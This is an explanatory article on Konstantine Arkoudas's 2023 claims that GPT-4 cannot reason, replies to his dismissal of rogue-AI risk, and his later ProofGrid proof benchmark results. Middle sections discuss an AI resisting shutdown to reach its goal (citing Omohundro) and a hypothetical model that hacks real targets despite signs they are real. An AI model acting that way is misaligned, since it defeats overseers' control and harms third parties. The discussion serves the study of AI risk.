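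He also said he had refuted the claim that GPT-4 reasons as well as an average person, but his evidence for this is much weaker because he tested no people. owenversteeg pointed out that fewer than one in ten of the 36 university students in Wason's original study chose the right cards. Arkoudas accepted that untrained people reason badly, and compared them to people who sing in the shower. But if the average person reasons badly, GPT-4's errors alone can't show that it reasons worse. Some of its errors, such as repeatedly insisting that 1 belongs to a list of even numbers, do look unlike anything a person would do, but others look quite ordinary.

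Arkoudas's claim that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable" of reasoning is universal, so a single instance of real reasoning would refute it. His answer was that he would attribute a person's successes to memory or cheating if they made such mistakes. That explanation is plausible for textbook questions but not for new ones, and he had written new problems to rule out memory. If the reported successes on those problems are accurate, "unreliable" describes GPT-4 in 2023 better than "incapable".

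Nobody seems to have published a rerun of all 21 problems on later models. An earlier list of failures soon became outdated. *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered a set of questions that GPT-2 had got wrong when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested it in 2020.

### Too stupid to be dangerous?

At the end of the paper, Arkoudas called scenarios in which a rogue AI subjugates humankind, or people use AI for sinister purposes, "exceedingly far-fetched, often to the point of absurdity". GPT-4 had wrongly placed Boston to the right of someone in South Dakota facing Texas. He thought it "at best comically premature" to design institutions to protect humanity from such a system or its descendants, and at worst a waste of people and money needed for more pressing problems.

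The worry about misdirected effort is still common. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) also argue in *AI going rogue?* that speculation about existential risk gets in the way of regulating the harms AI does now.

But the 21 problems are very weak evidence about later models. Arkoudas himself had insisted on judging each LLM's reasoning separately. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 reasoned better than GPT-4, though scores still vary with the wording of a question and the tools available. Any argument against safety policy based on GPT-4's poor reasoning has to be made again for each new model.

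Another commenter on Language Log objected that bad reasoning isn't much comfort if the system is in charge of something important. Floridi, who cites Arkoudas among the researchers documenting how LLMs fail, writes in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that doing things with zero intelligence "is sometimes very painful".

### Does a rogue AI have to want anything?

Arkoudas gives a different argument in a footnote. He writes that rogue AI would be absurd even if AI were already superhuman, because LLMs have no desires, beliefs or other mental states. He compares thinking otherwise to expecting a laptop to get wet because it is simulating a hurricane. He argues that only brains, or systems with the same "causal powers" as brains, can produce genuine mental states, and he denies that a computer running a neural network is such a system.

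He doesn't name a source for this, but both the phrase and the comparison go back to the philosopher John Searle. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, the man produces answers that could pass for a native speaker's without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding and, like Arkoudas, remarked that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. He argued that brains produce minds through their particular biology, and that a machine could do so only if it had causal powers equal to the brain's.

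Many philosophers reject the argument. A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Another is that some simulations are the real thing, since a computer that simulates a calculation has calculated. Wanting might be like the rainstorm or like the calculation, and it is hard to see how we could tell which, because Searle never specified which causal powers matter.

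An AI system could be dangerous even if it wants nothing in Arkoudas's sense. A chess program has no wants of that kind, but it still defends its king because it selects moves that make winning more likely. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the general point in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), where "drives" are tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. A system that picks actions because they serve a goal will tend to avoid being switched off, whether or not it feels anything, since it usually can't reach the goal once it is off. Similarly, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio locates the danger in what a system does, which is to act in the world in ways that could be catastrophic, with no human checking its actions.

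Arkoudas accepted this kind of definition for reasoning. He allowed that one could credit a model with an engineer's reasoning ability if it produced roughly the solutions an engineer would, however it arrived at them. One can also define pursuing a goal by what a system does, in which case the footnote doesn't rule out a rogue AI. But Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that choose actions effectively over many steps, and the GPT-4 that Arkoudas tested could hardly keep track of a list of numbers.

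The footnote doesn't rule out sinister human use either, because the human supplies the desire. The only remaining reason to dismiss such use is GPT-4's incompetence, which is a weaker obstacle to an attacker than to an engineer. Arkoudas wanted software that works on all inputs, whereas a criminal who can try a thousand times needs it to work only once. He was himself concerned that generative AI would spread buggy code at scale, a harm that requires neither a rogue machine nor a malicious person. He may have meant to dismiss only misuse on a dystopian scale, a position that would be easier to defend.

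### Harm without a wish to harm

Suppose a laboratory tests how well a model can hack. It tells the model that the targets are simulated, but a configuration mistake leaves the model connected to the internet. The model ignores signs that the targets are real and breaks into them.

This would be harmful goal-directed behavior, and the laboratory could establish that without deciding whether the model wants anything. Poor reasoning would not make the model safe, since misjudging the evidence is part of what goes wrong. But the case is very different from the scenario Arkoudas called absurd, because people set the task and made the configuration mistake, and the model is not trying to subjugate anyone.

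Newport takes this kind of harm seriously but doubts that superintelligence is coming. *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* blames negligence at OpenAI for an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the laboratories carry on as they are.

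## What have his tests of newer models found, and where does he work now?

At the end of *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas predicted that if LLMs got better at reasoning, checking their proofs would become more important, because people in science, medicine and engineering would need grounds for trusting the models' conclusions. A model could supply those grounds by writing its reasoning in a notation that a proof checker can read.

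In ProofGrid, the benchmark that Arkoudas and Batzoglou presented in November 2025, the model gets a prompt of a few pages that explains NDL with some examples, and then writes a proof in it. Athena runs the proof and reports the first error, if there is one, so nobody has to judge whether an argument is convincing, as Arkoudas had to with GPT-4.

An extended version, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), followed in spring 2026. It describes 15 tasks and tests 24 models released since late 2024, though only four attempted the longest problems. Most of the stronger of the 24 are reasoning models, which are LLMs trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs), to work through a problem at length before they answer.

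### Writing, checking and repairing proofs

In proof writing, the model receives premises and a conclusion and has to derive the conclusion from the premises. In proof checking, it receives a finished proof and has to decide whether the proof is correct and, if not, find and describe the first mistake.

Proof masking hides individual formulas and the names of rules. In the sample NDL proof, the line that derives C from not-A⇒C and not-A becomes "MASK9 by modus ponens on premise 2, MASK10", and the model has to work out that the missing items are C and not-A. Gap-filling removes whole stretches of a proof. There may be several correct ways to fill a gap, so any answer counts if the completed proof passes the checker.

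Models tend to do worse at filling gaps in a proof than at writing one from scratch, even though part of the work is already done. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% on basic proof writing and 75% on gap-filling. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest this is because a model filling gaps has to work out someone else's strategy instead of choosing its own.

The checking task also shows how tests that score only the final answer can overstate a model's ability, especially if the model is weak. Half of the 300 proofs in the basic set are correct, so random guessing would score about 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 51% of them, but its score fell to 23% when it also had to identify the error in a faulty proof. The same requirement lowered the score of OpenAI's o3 from 92% to 82% and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 97% to 94%.

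Even the stricter score is generous, since a model that calls a proof correct doesn't have to explain why. In a harder proof-checking set, only 53 of the 300 proofs are wrong, so a program that always answered "correct" would score 82%. GPT-5.2 scored 84% on all 300 proofs but 64% on the 53 faulty ones, and the second score better measures whether it can find a mistake.

### Basic proofs, scored in two ways

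The basic proof-writing set has 400 problems. They typically use three sentence letters, which allow only eight combinations of true and false. Nine in ten of the problems have a known proof of 36 lines or fewer.

| Model | Score with minor errors forgiven | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35% | 23% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 84% |
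| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 93% |

The two columns come from two versions of the proof checker. The strict one rejects any departure from the rules of NDL. The lenient one repairs missing brackets, ignores double negations and accepts the rule for extracting the left half of "A and B" when the model needed the rule for the right half. It still stops at a step whose conclusion doesn't follow.

In one example of a forgivable mistake, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a sound strategy for a long problem in clear English, then failed at the start of the formal proof because it had grouped "P and Q and R" as "(P and Q) and R" instead of "P and (Q and R)", the grouping given in the prompt. The two mean the same, but NDL's rule for taking the left half gives "P and Q" from the first and "P" from the second.

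Arkoudas and Batzoglou are ambivalent about penalizing such mistakes. They compare it to correcting the spelling in a love letter, but they also argue that a model that can't follow a few clearly stated rules, even when given examples, has failed at something basic. Someone who wants a trustworthy result can use the lenient checker, because its repairs preserve soundness. But those repairs contribute to the lenient score, so the strict score is a better guide to what the model can do without help.

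Arkoudas now describes language models very differently than he did in 2023, when he called GPT-4 "utterly incapable of reasoning". He and Batzoglou report "strikingly rapid advances as well as sharp remaining limitations", and they credit the best models with a largely sound grasp of how to plan a proof. The 24 models they tested do not include GPT-4. GPT-4o, a later model in the same family, came last on the basic set, but the checker still accepted its proofs for 15% of the 400 problems, or about 60, after at most minor repairs. None of the paper's listed contributions concerns AI risk, so it does not revisit his dismissal of rogue AI.

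### Broken circuits and missing tools

Strong results on the basic set don't reliably carry over to a second set of 200 problems, each describing a small circuit. For each gate, one premise is that if the gate works, its output depends correctly on its inputs. Two more premises are that the circuit's output should be on and that it is off. The model has to prove that at least one gate is broken.

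With minor errors forgiven, Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this in 94% of cases and GPT-4o in none. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model on the basic set, scored 14%. Under strict scoring, Gemini drops to 44% and GPT-5.1 falls from 82% to 3%. All 200 problems follow the same template, so a model that solves one may be able to reuse the method on the others. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than it would be on a varied set.

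The third set is more varied, with 300 problems from eight families that logicians know to be difficult. Full NDL proofs would be very long, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou replaced all the inference rules with one that lets a step state any sentence that follows from at most five sentences in the assumption base. A separate solver checks that it does. They added the limit after OpenAI's models tried to derive the conclusion from all the premises in a single step.

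Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 72%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 53%. The older o3 scored 22%, o4-mini 6%, and the open model Hermes 4 zero. The unfamiliar notation explains little of these results, because forgiving syntax errors raised the scores of all but three models by five points or less.

The kind of problem matters more. The best models solve nearly all the problems that require following a chain of implications, even a long one. No model reached 40% on the "subset cardinality" problems, which hide a simple count. Arkoudas and Batzoglou work through a small example that can be restated with four workers and three tools. Worker 1 can use tool A or C, worker 2 can use A or B, worker 3 can use only B, and worker 4 can use B or C. Each worker needs a tool, and no two can share one.

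This is impossible because there are more workers than tools. Worker 3 must take B, so worker 2 must take A and worker 4 must take C, which leaves nothing for worker 1. But the model gets only a list of formulas such as "P or Q" and "if P, then not R", with no mention of workers or tools, and it has to prove that one of them is false if the others are true. In larger problems of this kind, no small group of formulas is contradictory, so a solver that looks for local conflicts has a lot to search through. Counting would settle the question at once, but the formulas contain no numbers.

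Models can sometimes recover such a hidden structure. Another family of formulas encodes the problem of coloring a graph (a set of points joined by lines) with three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized this in more than a dozen of the 70 coloring problems. In one case it found four points that were all joined to each other, noted that three colors couldn't be enough, and based its proof on that.

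Arkoudas and Batzoglou use abstract formulas so that models cannot rely on mathematics they already know, but Gemini was plainly using what it knew about graphs. They reply that reconstructing a graph from a list of formulas is very different from remembering a proof, and that people who notice a disguised counting argument get credit for insight. That seems right, but then a high score on this set measures knowledge as well as reasoning.

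### What happens when proofs get long?

The checking, masking and gap-filling tasks also have sets of 50 much longer proofs, most of them hundreds of lines long. Only four models attempted these. Minor errors are not penalized in the scores below.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the proof | 44% | 64% | 48% | 65% |
| Restore masked items | 38% | 32% | 34% | 6% |
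| Fill the gaps | 51% | 35% | 25% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did best at checking and worst at both kinds of repair, while GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern. Evidently, a model that can produce a proof can't necessarily check one. With 50 problems, the margin of error is about 13 points for most of these scores, so the gap between 65% and 64% isn't meaningful. All four checking scores are poor compared with the 82% a model would have scored by answering "correct" every time, since 41 of the 50 proofs are correct.

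Individual steps are easier in the long masked proofs, which almost never hide a whole step, than in the short ones, which often do and leave no clue to what was there. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tried several of the long problems by hand and found they could make steady progress.

Small error rates can explain much of the decline. If a model restores each masked item correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, it restores all M items with probability p^M. At 99% accuracy per item, it completes a proof with 60 masks about 55% of the time. To do equally well with 600 masks, it needs 99.9% accuracy per item. A model that can handle every kind of step can therefore still fail on most long proofs.

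In the masking test, a model got no credit if it produced nothing within 30 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 returned no meaningful answer to about half of the long gap-filling problems. Such results show that the model didn't deliver a proof, but they are weaker evidence about whether it could have reasoned its way to one.

### Mistakes that a model can recognize

Arkoudas and Batzoglou are most concerned about what they call epistemic instability, in which a model's judgment of the same inference changes with the task. In one proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15". This is an elementary mistake, because A16 could be true and A15 false. When they asked GPT-5.2 separately whether A15 follows, it correctly answered that it does not and gave that counterexample.

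They repeated this with the nine best models on the third proof-writing set. From each proof that contained a logical error, they took one faulty step and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 faulty steps and supplied a counterexample to each. They also rated how hard the errors were to recognize, on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5. The average ratings ranged from 1.15 for GPT-5 to 1.74 for GPT-5.2.

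All the steps in this test were faulty, so a model that always answered "no" would also have had a perfect record. The counterexamples largely remove that concern, because a valid inference has no counterexamples.

The same instability appears when models check proofs. GPT-5 rejected a step from "not (not-A and C)" to "A or not-C" because it skipped an intermediate step with a double negation. Elsewhere it accepted a step from "not (not-B and A)" to "B or not-A", which skips the same intermediate step.

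To measure this, Arkoudas and Batzoglou propose an Epistemic Stability Index, which scores from 0 to 1 how well a model's outputs on one task agree with its outputs on a related one. For example, the index can compare the inferences a model makes in its proofs with its verdicts on the same inferences when they are presented alone. The index is separate from accuracy, so a model can do well on a task and still have low stability.

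They argue that a competent mathematician would not make such elementary mistakes, and that a beginner would make them consistently. They offer no human results to support this, which was also a weakness of the 2023 paper. People who understand a rule do slip when they are tired or have too much to keep track of. The models' slips are also fairly rare, with logical errors in roughly 1% of GPT-5.2's proof lines and 4% of GPT-5's. Their stronger argument is that a person who found such a mistake obvious would usually catch it on rereading, whereas these models submitted proofs that contained it.

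That suggests having the model check each step of its proof separately before submitting it. These results indicate that it would catch most of its logical errors. They don't show how many correct steps it would also reject, which may be a problem because models sometimes reject correct proofs in the checking tasks, including their own.

### Right answers, wrong reasons and the theorems of 2026

By late 2026, AI had proved major open theorems, and the proof assistant Lean had checked some of the proofs. Yet some models couldn't work out that four workers need more than three tools. This is partly because newer models have overtaken even the strongest ones in the ProofGrid tests. The conditions also differ, because ProofGrid is meant to measure what a model can do on its own, in a language that is new to it. A system that can submit a proof to Lean, read the error message and try again can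 correct mistakes that would invalidate a ProofGrid answer.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoided Lean because it is too large to explain in a prompt, so a test in Lean partly measures how much Lean a model saw in training. A single Lean command can also stand for thousands of elementary steps. These are good reasons to use NDL for testing, but they don't make Lean proofs any less valid. If anything, Lean's role in the new results supports the 2023 forecast, though with a much more widely used checker than Athena.

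Researchers still disagree about how often models reach right answers for wrong reasons. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but ranked in the bottom half on ProofGrid. They take this as a sign that models can use remembered facts and shortcuts when the mathematics is familiar. But the gap could also mean that finding a numerical answer and writing a complete proof are different skills, as they are for many students.

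Their own results also include many cases of the opposite problem, where a model had the right reasons but wrote them down wrongly. A checked proof can settle only part of the dispute. It shows that the written argument is valid, but the model may have reached its conclusion some other way and constructed the argument afterwards. That doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether the conclusion is true.

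### System 2 Labs and KInIT

Arkoudas and Batzoglou give Arkoudas's affiliation as "System 2 Labs" on their November 2025 paper and as "System 2 Labs, USA" on their April 2026 preprint. They don't explain on either title page what System 2 Labs is. The name echoes "System 2", psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking.

The Slovak institute KInIT lists Arkoudas as a research consultant. An apparently older version of its page lists him as a visiting principal researcher. According to both versions, which are undated, he consults for several AI companies and researches reasoning in LLMs.
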